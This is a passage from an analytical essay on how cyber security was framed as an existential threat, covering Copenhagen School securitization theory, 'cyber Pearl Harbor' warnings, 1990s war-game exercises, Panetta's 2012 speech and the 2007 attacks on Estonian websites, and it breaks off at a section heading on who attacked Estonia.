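# The Hypersecuritization of Cyberspace as a Precedent for AI Risk Framing

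## What securitization means and the three forms it took in cyber security

In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal political rules. Hypersecuritization, a term used mainly about cyber security, is securitization through scenarios of instant, cascading disaster that have not yet happened. From the early 1990s, American officials, experts and companies warned that people with computers could black out cities, empty banks and crash trains. Over the next three decades, governments gave armed forces and intelligence agencies much of the work of preventing such attacks. Some warnings about artificial intelligence now resemble these, so what happened in cyber security matters.

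The political scientist Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, who works on the ethics of information technology, gave hypersecuritization its present meaning in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). They argued that warnings about computers take three characteristic forms, each of which reinforces the others.

In 1991 an American scientific board published *Computers at Risk*, one of the first documents to use the phrase "cyber security". President Clinton set up a Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection in 1996, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Bush administration gave cyber security a prominent place in the new Department of Homeland Security and issued a *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* (2003). In 2007 a wave of attacks took Estonian government, bank and news websites offline. Newspapers called it the first war in cyberspace, and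 by 2008 NATO was backing a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. In 2010 researchers found Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American intelligence agencies' internet surveillance. Attackers hit Ukraine's energy sector in 2015, and in 2016 NATO added cyberspace to land, sea and air as an area to defend. WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded payment, spread to over 150 countries in 2017, and in February 2022 Russia disabled satellite modems that Ukraine's military relied on. Olteanu (2024), in *The Copenhagen School's widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity*, was still disputing how to classify these events, and by 2026 the warnings had extended to AI systems that attack computers.

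### Securitization theory

Securitization theory took shape in Copenhagen as the Cold War ended. Many scholars then wanted to widen the study of security beyond armies, to pollution, migration or poverty. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver complained that they assumed security is an objective condition and that more of it is always better. Wæver proposed studying what people do when they use the word. Some statements perform an action, as when someone makes a promise, places a bet or names a ship. Philosophers call these speech acts. A head of state who calls something a security problem also performs a speech act, by claiming a special right to use whatever means will stop the threat.

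Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full theory in *Security* (1998), the founding text of what other scholars named the Copenhagen School. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* illustrates the theory's parts with Covid-19. In March 2020, President Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were at war and that new restrictions were necessary for their security. Macron is the securitizing actor, the person who presents the issue as a threat to survival. The referent object, the thing supposedly in danger, is the nation and its cohesion. The audience is the French public. The extraordinary measures are the lockdown, which hardly anyone would have accepted for seasonal flu a few months earlier.

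None of this makes the virus imaginary. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and Macron's speech was a securitizing move all the same.

A securitizing move can fail. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's definition, under which securitization succeeds only once a political community shares the understanding that something is an existential threat and that it calls for urgent, exceptional measures. The speaker and the setting also matter. In 2020, Swedish leaders mostly avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility. In some other countries, leaders declared war on the coronavirus, but politicians still demanded more parliamentary scrutiny and milder rules.

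Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a range from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. They called an issue non-politicized if the state didn't deal with it at all. Hansen and Nissenbaum pointed out that this leaves the category empty, since the state regulates almost everything in some way. They redefined it to cover issues that draw little attention and that officials settle by consensus and technical rules, such as the make-up of each year's flu vaccine. Hospital budgets are politicized because parties fight over them in public and propose different policies. A lockdown by decree is securitized. Under the revised definition, an issue can leave political debate either by being treated as an emergency or by becoming a routine matter for experts, and computer issues did both.

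Copenhagen School writers generally regard securitization as a failure to deal with a problem through ordinary politics. Wæver's slogan was less security and more politics. They prefer desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary political debate. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, found that scholars had used this word for four different things. Sometimes the parties stop talking about an issue in security terms while the larger conflict still looms, as in the détente of the Cold War. Sometimes a new threat takes the old one's place. Sometimes the parties resolve the danger and the issue returns to normal politics. Sometimes the issue drops out of sight, along with the people it endangers. Only the return to normal politics is clearly what the theory's founders wanted, so anyone who reports that an issue has "desecuritized"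 should say which of these happened.

Other scholars think the founders were too pessimistic, and that a real emergency can justify emergency politics. Stefan Elbe's research on HIV/AIDS, as summarized by Baele and Thomson, illustrates the trade-off. Calling the epidemic a security threat put it high on the agenda and released money. It also favoured national responses over international cooperation, and shifted work from civil society toward military and intelligence organizations with the power to override patients' civil liberties.

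### From computer security to cyber security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. For example, a bank's login page might set aside memory for a name of 100 characters but never check whether a visitor has typed more. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the vulnerability. Here it would be an overlong name, written so that the extra characters spill into neighbouring memory and make the machine run the attacker's commands. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so called because the maker has had zero days to work on a repair. Once the maker issues a patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but computers without the patch remain vulnerable.

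Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, banking and transport. It became a cyber security concern because computers came to run it. The 2003 *National Strategy* listed electrical transformers, trains, pipeline pumps, chemical vats and radars among the physical objects that networks control. A flaw in the software that runs a pump can cause physical damage, unlike a flaw in a word processor. An "attack" can be much less serious than the word suggests. The Department of Homeland Security's definition, which AFPC (2016) reprinted in a primer on cyber security, includes any attempt to gain unauthorized access, so guessing passwords counts as an attack just as shutting down a power station does.

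For most computer scientists, computer security means writing programs with few serious bugs and building systems that outsiders find hard to enter. It covers accidents as well as attacks, because software and hardware can fail on their own. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe cyber security as computer security plus securitization, and they find both in *Computers at Risk*. The report defined security in technical terms, as protecting data from unwanted disclosure, modification or destruction. It also warned that a terrorist might soon do more damage "with a keyboard than with a bomb", and that the country's luck was about to run out. Later officials explicitly described a threat to national survival. Gizmodo quotes Steven Chabinsky, of the FBI's cyber division, warning that the cyber threat could challenge the country's "very existence".

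### Whether cyber security is a sector of its own

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had divided security into military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. A sector in this sense is more a way of looking at security than a separate area of it. Each has its own typical referent objects, threats and arguments that something is at stake. In 1998 they considered adding a sector for computers and decided against it. They treated the Pentagon's warnings about hackers and critical infrastructure as an attempted securitization that had "no cascading effects on other security issues".

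By 2009, Hansen and Nissenbaum thought this was wrong for two reasons. First, the Clinton commission, the 2003 strategy and the NATO centre in Tallinn showed that the attempt at securitization had succeeded. Second, cyber security clearly affected other areas of security. Armed forces had built their weapons and communications on digital technology. Governments in China, Singapore and Myanmar justified internet controls by appealing to national culture and regime survival, and companies wanted the state to protect their transactions and intellectual property.

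Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that a network becomes a matter of national survival only when someone ties it to a collective object such as the economy, society or the state. Someone might warn, for example, that if the network fails, people cannot get money, planes cannot fly and the army cannot communicate. Similarly, an individual's stolen passwords are a private misfortune until someone describes them as a weak point in the country's defences. On Hansen and Nissenbaum's account, cyber securitization consists mostly of making these connections.

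### Hypersecuritization, everyday security practices and technification

Hansen and Nissenbaum's main example of a disaster scenario is "The Day After... in Cyberspace II", a 1996 exercise run by RAND, an American research institute with long-standing military ties. In the exercise, unspecified Russians electronically looted European and American banks, and viruses caused financial havoc and plane and train crashes. Power failed at airbases, cash machines and news broadcasts malfunctioned, and someone manipulated the stock market.

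Every securitization includes a warning about what will happen "if we do not act". In hypersecuritization, the warning is of many severe harms, each linked to the next, that would arrive nearly at once and on a scale that has never occurred before. The lack of precedent makes such a warning harder to support. People who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and environmental campaigners can show photographs of dead forests. People who warned of cyber disaster had to draw on other historical events, which is where phrases like "electronic Pearl Harbor" came from. The speed of the predicted disaster also matters politically. Environmental damage usually builds up over years, which leaves time for argument, but a disaster that unfolds in minutes leaves none, so any response must be in place beforehand.

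Everyday security practices tie large threats to ordinary people's experience and make those people responsible for security. The familiar experience helps make up for the lack of a precedent for a major cyber disaster. Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that the looted banks in RAND's scenario seem much more credible to someone whose own card has been abused online, which is far more common than seeing a bank's ledgers wiped. Disruption can also occur without an attacker, as in June 2007, when a server breakdown at the Danish Medicines Agency left 20,000 Danes without their prescriptions. Ordinary people are possible accomplices as well as victims, because an attacker can take over a careless person's computer and use it against others without the owner noticing. The 2003 National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace accordingly told each American who depends on cyberspace to secure the part of it that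 they own.

A stolen card number shows that card fraud happens, but it is weak evidence that the same people could empty a bank, or many banks on one day. That depends on how banks separate their systems, what backups they keep and how quickly they can reverse a transfer. Cardholders don't know these things, so the question goes to experts. Technification means presenting an issue as a technical matter for experts, and therefore as politically neutral. Presenting an issue this way implies that only specialists can judge it and that they merely serve a goal everyone already shares. The first claim is often reasonable, but the second can hide political choices that knowledge of networks can't settle, such as how much surveillance to accept for safer banking and whether the bank or the customer should bear the loss.

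The three forms reinforce one another. The imagined disaster seems too grave to leave to amateurs, which raises the experts' standing. The experts then affirm that the threat is real and tell cardholders which precautions to take, and taking them reminds cardholders of the danger each time. Secrecy makes these links harder to test, because militaries and companies withhold much of the information an outsider would need to follow the experts' disagreements.

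Hansen and Nissenbaum conclude that treating cyber security as an emergency and treating it as a technical matter both take it out of politics. A calmer tone therefore doesn't prove desecuritization. If officials stop talking about catastrophe but a technical agency quietly keeps using the same powers, public debate still hasn't returned.

### Why the definition leaves out exaggeration

Buzan coined "hypersecuritization" in a 2004 book on the United States and the great powers to describe "a tendency both to exaggerate threats and to resort to excessive countermeasures". Hansen and Nissenbaum kept the term but dropped exaggeration from its definition.

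They cut "exaggerated" from the definition for two reasons. To call a threat exaggerated, an analyst needs to know how large it really is, and studying how people talk about threats cannot show that. People also tend to apply the label after the fact, calling a warning foresight if it persuaded its audience and hype if it didn't, so "exaggerated" reflects whether the warning worked rather than how it was built. The remaining definition covers only the form of the warning, which presents threats as sudden, interlocking, huge in scale and so far without precedent.

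People can therefore hypersecuritize a threat that is entirely real, since something that has not happened may still happen. Anyone who warned in 2019 that a new virus might close borders, schools and factories on several continents within weeks was giving a warning of much the same form, and was right. The comparison is imperfect because the influenza of 1918 gave such warnings a precedent that cyber warnings lack. A warning of this form can also be nonsense, so judging it requires looking at the evidence about capabilities, defences and motives.

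People easily overlook this distinction. *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, by Lacy and Prince, is sympathetic to Hansen and Nissenbaum, but it explains hypersecuritization as expanding a problem to the point where "threats can be exaggerated" and countermeasures become excessive. That is close to Buzan's version, which Hansen and Nissenbaum had revised. The slip is understandable, because a scenario without precedent is open to the charge of exaggeration, while the size of the imagined disaster makes it risky to ignore. Sceptics count each year without such a disaster as evidence of hype, and those who warn of it put the same year down to luck that cannot last.

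The narrower definition does not help determine whether the response is out of proportion to the danger, which is the question voters and ministers most want answered. Hansen and Nissenbaum could show how a warning gains authority, but they would have needed a different kind of inquiry to judge whether it deserved any.

### Objections to the theory

Much of the criticism concerns the theory's reliance on speeches. Photographs, border fences and shared police databases can all make people see refugees as a danger without any leader declaring anything. Baele and Thomson trace the work of many scholars who have widened the theory to include these. The criticism has some force for cyber security, because intelligence agencies do much of their work hidden from any audience. Hansen raised an opposite problem in 2000, which she called "silent security". People whom a regime represses may be in great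 danger and unable to say so. Critics also fault researchers for rarely explaining how they chose the speeches they analyse. Hansen and Nissenbaum's case rests largely on a few American policy documents and Western press reports about Estonia.

Securitization theory has an acknowledged Western slant. It assumes a normal politics that emergency measures can break with and a public whose consent matters, and both are hard to find under an authoritarian government. Some scholars have therefore called the framework parochial, while others have applied it to China after adjusting what "audience" and "extraordinary" mean. Lacy and Prince want researchers to study particular places instead of a generic non-Western threat, and suggest subjects such as mobile money in Ghana and Nigeria or the conflict over bloggers in Bangladesh.

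Lacy and Prince also argue that technical authority can hide real threats, whereas Hansen and Nissenbaum feared it would lend weight to inflated ones. They borrow the phrase "organised irresponsibility" from the sociologist Ulrich Beck to ask what happens when officials, managers and researchers agree among themselves on what counts as safe. In 2017, British hospitals cancelled 6,900 appointments during a ransomware attack after NHS trusts had failed to follow security recommendations. In 2016, thieves attempted fraudulent transfers of $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank, which had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect to the international payment network. The attack resembled the bank looting in the 1996 scenario on a smaller scale, and the thieves got in through cheap equipment that nobody had treated as an emergency.

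Scholars still dispute whether cyber security is a sector of its own. Olteanu grants that governments have securitized it but denies that this makes it a sector. Governments have also securitized terrorism, with institutions and strategies to match, and the theory has no terrorism sector. A sector needs its own referent objects and actors, and Olteanu finds none: a threatened military network belongs to military security, online banking belongs to economic security, and the people who raise the alarm are mostly those who already spoke for those fields. Olteanu adds that many of the weaknesses lie inside the organization, in outdated software, poor procedures and untrained staff, which makes it awkward to blame everything on an outside enemy. Olteanu also lists some points in favor of a separate sector. For instance, states that trade heavily with one another still spy on each other's networks,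 as if cyber conflict were separate from their economic relations. Buzan said in a 2018 interview that the list of sectors was not fixed and that a case could be made either way.

In 1998, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde left cyber security out of their list of security sectors because it seemed to affect no other sector. Olteanu also leaves it out, but because it affects all of them. Olteanu's view of the facts is therefore closer to Hansen and Nissenbaum's than to that of the 1998 book, whose conclusion the article defends. If Olteanu is right about the classification, the three forms still apply, but as ways of arguing that can appear in any sector and about any technology, including AI.

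## Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

The security writer Winn Schwartau coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying to Congress in 1991, according to the Journal of Information Warfare's profile *Winn Schwartau*. The phrase compared a possible attack by hackers to Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, which killed 2,402 people and brought the United States into the Second World War. Officials later replaced "electronic" with "cyber", and the phrase became the best-known example of hypersecuritization in the debate over cybersecurity.

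James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, observed in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012) that there was plenty of warning in 1941 and that commanders did little about it. Anyone who predicts another Pearl Harbor is therefore also criticizing the audience for ignoring the signs.

Perera (2012), in *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, searched the Nexis news archive to trace the phrase's history. The search missed Schwartau but found statements by several senior officials. In June 1996 the CIA's director, John Deutch, warned of "electronic Pearl Harbor" attacks on vital information systems. A month later Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick told a Senate subcommittee that the country would at some point suffer a cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor and should not wait for that wake-up call. In June 1998 Senator Jon Kyl told another hearing that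 the analogy did not quite work because the real danger was worse. The phrase became far more common after 11 September 2001.

### How a scenario is built

A typical scenario describes separate failures happening at once and a public that has paid no attention, then ends with a demand to act now. *Computers at Risk* contained most of these elements in 1991. Its first paragraph says that computers control power delivery, communications, aviation and financial services. It blames the weak safeguards on commercial systems on limited awareness among developers, managers and the general population, and it calls on the country to start building trustworthy systems.

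The opening argument of *Computers at Risk* lists bad design and accidents alongside deliberate attack, and does not describe one attacker bringing everything down on the same day. The report concedes that no systematic attempt to subvert a critical system was yet known to have succeeded. Most of its remedies are engineering and management measures, such as independent evaluation of security features.

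RAND's 1996 exercise with the looted banks was a sequel. A post to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1996) describes it as a one-day event for about 60 people, sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The original ran six times between January and June 1995, and its designers explained in unusual detail how they put it together. It is set in 2000, when Iran is threatening Saudi Arabia and American forces are preparing to deploy. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) recounts how a logic bomb (hidden code that does its damage when triggered) crashes a passenger train on the line along the north-east coast. Cash machines at Georgia's two largest bank chains malfunction. Then CNN, which has been reporting these events, loses its satellite signal.

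*Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a series of exercises in which players first face a crisis, then its aftermath, and finally return to "the day before" to choose measures that might have prevented it. More than 170 people took part, including four-star officers and company chiefs. The designers set the crisis in the Persian Gulf because senior players would find it more credible than the three alternatives considered: a Chinese move to dominate the region around Taiwan, a Russian crime syndicate diverting nuclear material, and a revolution in Mexico. They then increased the number and strength of the computer attacks and reduced the conventional fighting.

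They also admitted to "purposely bringing together in one concentrated period" the worst version of each threat they had come across, in a field with no base of experience to check it against. This is a reasonable way to run an exercise, just as an engineer may overload a model bridge to find out which part gives way first. But the exercise gave no evidence about how likely such an attack was.

The players never agreed on how grave the threat was, but Molander and colleagues noticed that the players' concern almost always grew during an exercise, and said their own had too. They took this as a sign that people were learning how hard the problems were. That may be right, but several hours of hand-picked worst cases would probably make people more worried even if they learned nothing true. The players' main recommendations were a single point of leadership in the White House, a "minimum essential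 information infrastructure" that would keep the country working through an attack, and an immediate risk assessment, which would come only after the scenario had persuaded people that they needed one.

John Pike, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Nextgov that such exercises had a lot of influence because of who took part. After a day of playing a presidential adviser in a disaster, a participant returns to a job that involves real budgets.

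### Eligible Receiver and the evidence officials offered

In 1997 the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a team of about 30 to 35 people played the attackers. In a 1998 speech, John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, called the result startling. He said the team had not been allowed to switch off the nation's power, "but we made them prove that they knew how to do it".

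In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998, George Smith complained that the Pentagon would not release any proof, on the ground that it had to protect sensitive information. One part of the exercise was public, and Smith thought it was silly. The attackers would send a mass email claiming that the 911 emergency number had failed, everyone would call 911 to check, and the calls would crash the system. Smith pointed out that people would look to television for news of a national emergency, that internet users were used to hoaxes, and that many of the poorer city residents who depended on 911 had no email.

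Smith also traced the claim, repeated in hundreds of articles and reports, that hackers broke into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Defense Information Systems Agency had received reports of about 500 incidents that year. It believed that victims reported only 0.2 per cent of intrusions, or one in 500, so it multiplied 500 by 500. Almost the whole figure comes from the guess about reporting. *War in Cyberspace*, a 1998 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that victims reported about 17 per cent of attacks on communications and data networks to the police. At that rate, 500 reports would mean about 3,000 intrusions. The two percentages describe different networks and different kinds of report, so neither corrects the other, but people could cite whichever one supported the estimate they wanted.

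Smith also underestimated computer viruses, arguing that they were useless as weapons because they spread unpredictably and a military would struggle to recruit people to write good ones. Stuxnet later showed that a state could build such a weapon, though Smith was right that it would need intimate knowledge of its target. Because the details of Eligible Receiver were secret, a reader in 1998 had no good way to tell which of Smith's doubts would prove correct.

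### Panetta's speech and what followed

Leon Panetta had been warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" for some time before the speech that made the phrase famous. *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?* (NC JOLT, 2016) quotes him saying at the 2011 hearing on his nomination as Secretary of Defense that the next Pearl Harbor could be a cyberattack that crippled the electrical grid and the financial system. He repeated the warning at length on 11 October 2012, in a speech to business executives aboard an old aircraft carrier in New York.

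Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, first described attacks that had already happened. Attackers had slowed American banks' websites by flooding them with traffic, and a virus called Shamoon had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Intruders had also got into the control systems of some American infrastructure, although Panetta did not say where or what they did there. Panetta then warned that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water, or shut down power across large parts of the country. In the worst case they would do several of these at once, together with a physical attack, and the result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that paralysed the nation. Panetta described the situation as "a pre-9/11 moment".

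The first half of the speech was solid but gave only limited support to the second. Wiping an oil company's computers is very costly, but it is a different task from derailing a train. The department had advertised newly declassified information, but Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* found that it had been on technology news sites for two months.

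Panetta wanted fairly ordinary measures. The Cybersecurity Act of 2012, then stuck in the Senate, would have promoted baseline security standards for power plants, waterworks and pipelines, and let companies pass threat information to the government without fear of lawsuits. General Keith Alexander, who led both the National Security Agency and the military's new Cyber Command, made the same case on the same day. Alexander said in Nextgov's *Panetta, Alexander stress urgency of cyberdefense* (2012) that industry owned 90 per cent of cyberspace and that the government could not easily exchange information with it.

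The bill failed despite the speech. Senators had blocked it in August, and they blocked it again in November, when it received 51 of the 60 votes needed to move ahead. In February 2013 President Obama signed an executive order that told agencies to share more threat information and had the National Institute of Standards and Technology write a voluntary security framework. An executive order could not shield companies from lawsuits, and Congress did not provide that protection until 2015.

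The military side went better. Panetta told the executives that the department was spending over $3 billion a year on cyber security and looking for ways to strengthen Cyber Command. It was also finalizing rules that would make it responsible for defending the nation, as well as its own networks, against cyberattack. In *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command*, Stone credits the speech with much of what came later. Panetta told Stone that he had wanted partly to show the young command's leaders that the department supported them, and called the language a form of "shock therapy". Edward Wittenstein of Yale said it conveyed urgency to the members of Congress whose support the command needed. In August 2017 the Trump administration raised Cyber Command to the top tier of military commands.

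It is hard to say how much of this the speech caused. The new rules were nearly finished when Panetta spoke, and his successor, Chuck Hagel, promised "restraint" in 2014. The promotion came five years after the warning, under a different president. The half of the programme that imposed duties on private companies needed a majority large enough to overcome opponents in the Senate, and the warning of a national catastrophe did not produce one. The Pentagon needed much less help to reorganize its own forces. By the Copenhagen School's test of acceptance, Panetta's move succeeded only in part.

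### Who made the claims and how the press carried them

Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the analogy from 1991 to the eve of the 2016 presidential election. They combined a content analysis, which sorts many texts into categories, with a close reading of the rhetoric. They found that the analogy's meaning had stayed largely stable and centred on catastrophic physical damage. Government officials did the most to drive the fear, and news media repeated their claims uncritically. These claims often lacked supporting evidence and were often vague about who would attack.

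*Beyond Cyber-Doom*, an earlier essay by Lawson published by the Mercatus Center, traces how the supposed enemy kept changing. In the 1980s it was foreign spies, and in the 1990s it was terrorists without a state. Officials early in the Bush administration focused on hostile states. Terrorists returned after September 2001, and states, now including Iraq, returned before the 2003 invasion. A cyber-doom scenario, meaning an imagined cyberattack that disables much of a society at once, could survive these changes because the damage it described did not depend on who the attacker was.

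Straub (2021), in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, says the term has no clear meaning, which seems to contradict Lawson and Middleton. Both can be right, because officials who predicted a cyber Pearl Harbor mostly meant blackouts and crashes, while people looking for one in the news applied the term to much smaller events. Strategic Study India (2015) republished an essay objecting to its use for the hacking of Sony's film studio and the theft of personnel files from the Office of Personnel Management, neither of which did damage comparable to the attack on Pearl Harbor. By the end of 2020, Lawson and Valeriano (2020), in *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't*, complained that some people thought a cyber Pearl Harbor had happened twice in two months. One supposed case rested on false claims about the presidential election, and the other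 was SolarWinds, an intrusion into government networks that they classed as espionage.

The best figures on the press come from Jarvis, Macdonald and Whiting (2015), in *Constructing Cyberterrorism as a Security Threat*. They searched 31 news outlets in seven countries for "cyberterrorism" and two variants, and found 535 items published between January 2008 and June 2013. In 135 of these the subject came up only in passing. They coded the tone of the other 400:

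| Tone of the item | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 268 | 67% |
| Concerned, with some scepticism | 33 | 8% |
| Balanced | 26 | 7% |
| Sceptical, with some concern | 4 | 1% |
| Sceptical | 8 | 2% |
| None of these, often purely descriptive | 61 | 15% |

Tabloid coverage was the most alarmed, but tabloids produced only 31 of the 400 items, so most of the alarm came from broadsheets and broadcasters. The busiest month was October 2010, when Stuxnet was in the news and the British government had just ranked cyberattack among the top threats to the country and allocated £650 million to counter it while cutting other defence spending. One newspaper told readers to fight cyber war "before planes fall out of sky". Another described a digital Pearl Harbour in which the power failed, supermarket shelves emptied and riots broke out after a fortnight, and said the government was considering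 this sort of possibility.

The search terms probably bias the results. Journalists who thought cyberterrorism was a poor category had reason to avoid the word, and their articles on fraud or spying would not be in the sample. Jarvis and colleagues also did not assess whether the coverage was accurate, because they were studying how the press helps to make something a security threat. Still, the count shows that newspaper readers who came across the word in those years were very unlikely to see any doubt expressed about it.

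### Whether frightening people works

Officials who use such scenarios assume that fear gets people to act. Psychologists have found that these messages, which they call fear appeals, change behaviour more when they also tell people that the recommended action works. A warning to install an update because it closes the hole attackers use meets this condition, but a scenario about the national grid mostly doesn't, because listeners can do little about the grid.

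In 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a drama about a cyberattack that cuts off the country's electricity. Lawson and three colleagues analysed what viewers tweeted as they watched, and published a paper on the "cyber-doom effect" in 2016. GrECo's *Does Fear Work?* reports that some viewers expressed more concern and urgency, but presents the study as a lesson in how fear appeals can backfire. The tweets are weak evidence either way, because the people who posted them were self-selected, there was no comparison group who watched something calmer, and tweets sent during the broadcast can't show whether anyone later acted differently.

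Reid (2019), in *The Birth of a Domain*, asked why people fear cyberattacks. Polls showed Americans more afraid of them than of terrorism or violent crime, yet Reid could find no record of a death from a cyberattack. Reid attributed the fear to the technology. Offensive troops massed on a border look different from defensive troops dug in behind it, but the victim of a network intrusion can't tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence for defence or planting a virus for later use. People also believe that attack beats defence in cyberspace, which makes them hopeful about their own side's cyber weapons. Reid tested these ideas in survey experiments on 1,000 American residents and 64 cyber experts, partly by asking people to classify intelligence-gathering operations by the United States and by an enemy.

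If Reid is right, the public would be uneasy about cyberattacks even if nobody had ever mentioned Pearl Harbor, and the officials Lawson and Middleton discuss were shaping a fear that already had other causes. The two accounts are compatible, but they lead to different advice. Calmer speeches would help if the fear comes from officials' rhetoric, but they would not make intrusions any less ambiguous.

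### The dispute over the warning

Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, defended the phrase in the Christian Science Monitor. Baker judged adversaries by their capabilities rather than their intentions. He argued that anyone good enough to spy on a network is good enough to cause something that would feel like a cyber Pearl Harbor. His claim about capability is persuasive, because spying and sabotage often require the same access. But whether an attack comes also depends on intentions. Perera objected that Japan attacked in 1941 for strategic reasons, in a conflict everyone knew about, and that nobody using the analogy could say who the Japanese were supposed to be. Perera added that, given Stuxnet, Americans would have trouble explaining why they were not the Japanese in the analogy.

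Defenders can also say that nobody listened to the quieter warnings. *Computers at Risk* reported in 1991 that organizations were not using existing security techniques, and that attention outside government came in spurts after well-publicized incidents. In 2012 Panetta was still complaining that too few companies had invested in even basic security. It is understandable that people who had given the same basic advice for twenty years would turn to more dramatic language. But people had been hearing about an electronic Pearl Harbor for twenty years as well, which weakens the defence, because the dramatic warnings had not persuaded enough companies either.

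Some critics questioned the motive behind the phrase. John Robb, a former special operations pilot, called it "just a funding term". Others accepted the danger but objected to the analogy. John Arquilla, of the Naval Postgraduate School, argued that cyberspace has no "Battleship Row" where a single attack could do so much harm, but he warned that attacks on infrastructure could cripple armed forces in the field.

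The most serious criticism of the "cyber Pearl Harbor" image is that it had officials watching for the wrong kind of attack. In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and leaked them during the presidential campaign, without causing any blackouts. Lawson and Middleton, writing for the defence news site C4ISRNET, argued that years of worry about doomsday had made it harder for the country to see actual threats. They quoted Lewis, who said that by concentrating on infrastructure the United States had built "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around". The 2012 bill lends this some support, since its standards were for power plants and pipelines and would not have protected a political party's email.

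It is hard to prove, even in hindsight, that the "cyber Pearl Harbor" analogy left officials unprepared for Russia's operation during the 2016 election. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress before the election that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, so at least the head of American intelligence was not misled by the phrase, and the Russian operation still worked. Showing that the analogy was to blame would require evidence of decisions in which officials passed over espionage or election security because they were focused on the power grid. The grid was also a reasonable concern, as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's energy sector had shown. Lawson and Middleton themselves call the security of critical infrastructure a real concern, but they object to letting a single image stand for all of it.

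Lewis had wanted to get rid of that image for years. Lewis met with a group of security specialists who once offered a free pizza dinner to anyone who could think of a better name. No entry, including "Digital Dunkirk", won much support.

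## How Estonia 2007 and Stuxnet became evidence of cyber war

For sixteen years after Schwartau's testimony, people who warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor could cite no large attack. Then Estonian websites were attacked in 2007, and Stuxnet, a sabotage program aimed at Iran, was discovered in 2010. Officials, journalists and scholars cited both as evidence that cyber war had begun. The Estonian attacks are much weaker evidence than Stuxnet, and even Stuxnet bore little resemblance to an electronic Pearl Harbor.

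### What happened in Estonia

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from a park in central Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many of the country's ethnic Russians took this as a threat to their status, while ethnic Estonians tended to see the memorial as a relic of Soviet occupation. Hansen and Nissenbaum, who used Estonia as the test case for their theory, record that the protests led to 1,300 arrests, 100 injuries and one death. Attacks on Estonian websites began at about the same time. They lasted three weeks, according to NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre in Riga.

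Most were distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker sends a website so much junk traffic that it fills the connection or keeps the servers busy, and real visitors can't get through. The attacker doesn't need to break in, the stored data stays intact, and the site comes back when the junk traffic stops or the site's operators manage to filter it out. One computer rarely sends enough traffic, so attackers use botnets, which are networks of computers they control without the owners' knowledge. Botnets supply both the bandwidth and the means of managing the attack (Nazario, 2008, *Political DDoS around the world*). Nazario worked for Arbor Networks, which had tracked tens of thousands of these attacks.

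NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia* describes botnets as well as two crude methods, simple floods of test messages and a campaign on internet forums urging people to bombard Estonian addresses with email. InternetNews' *Estonia Under Russian Cyber Attack?* reports that Arbor counted 128 separate attacks in two weeks. The largest sent 90 megabits of data a second and lasted up to ten hours, according to *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, a page by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The page also repeats the Estonian defence minister's statement that the attackers commanded nearly a million hijacked computers.

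A million computers sharing a flood of that size would each have sent 90 bits a second, or about eleven letters of text. A few hundred home computers on the broadband of the time could have produced the same flood. The minister's number is still possible, because Arbor didn't see all the traffic and different machines may have joined in on different days, but it is a poor measure of how strong the attacks were.

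The floods brought down the websites of the president, parliament, several government agencies, news organizations and the two largest banks. Intruders also posted a fake apology from the prime minister and gave his photograph a Hitler moustache. The outages mattered more in Estonia than they would have elsewhere because the country had moved so much of its banking and government online. Still, one bank's online service was down for only about an hour, the attackers did not get into the systems that run electricity, energy or traffic, and the one death occurred in the street protests. The Infosec Institute, a training company, reports that the emergency number 112 also failed for a while. If so, that was the most dangerous effect of the attacks.

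### Who attacked Estonia

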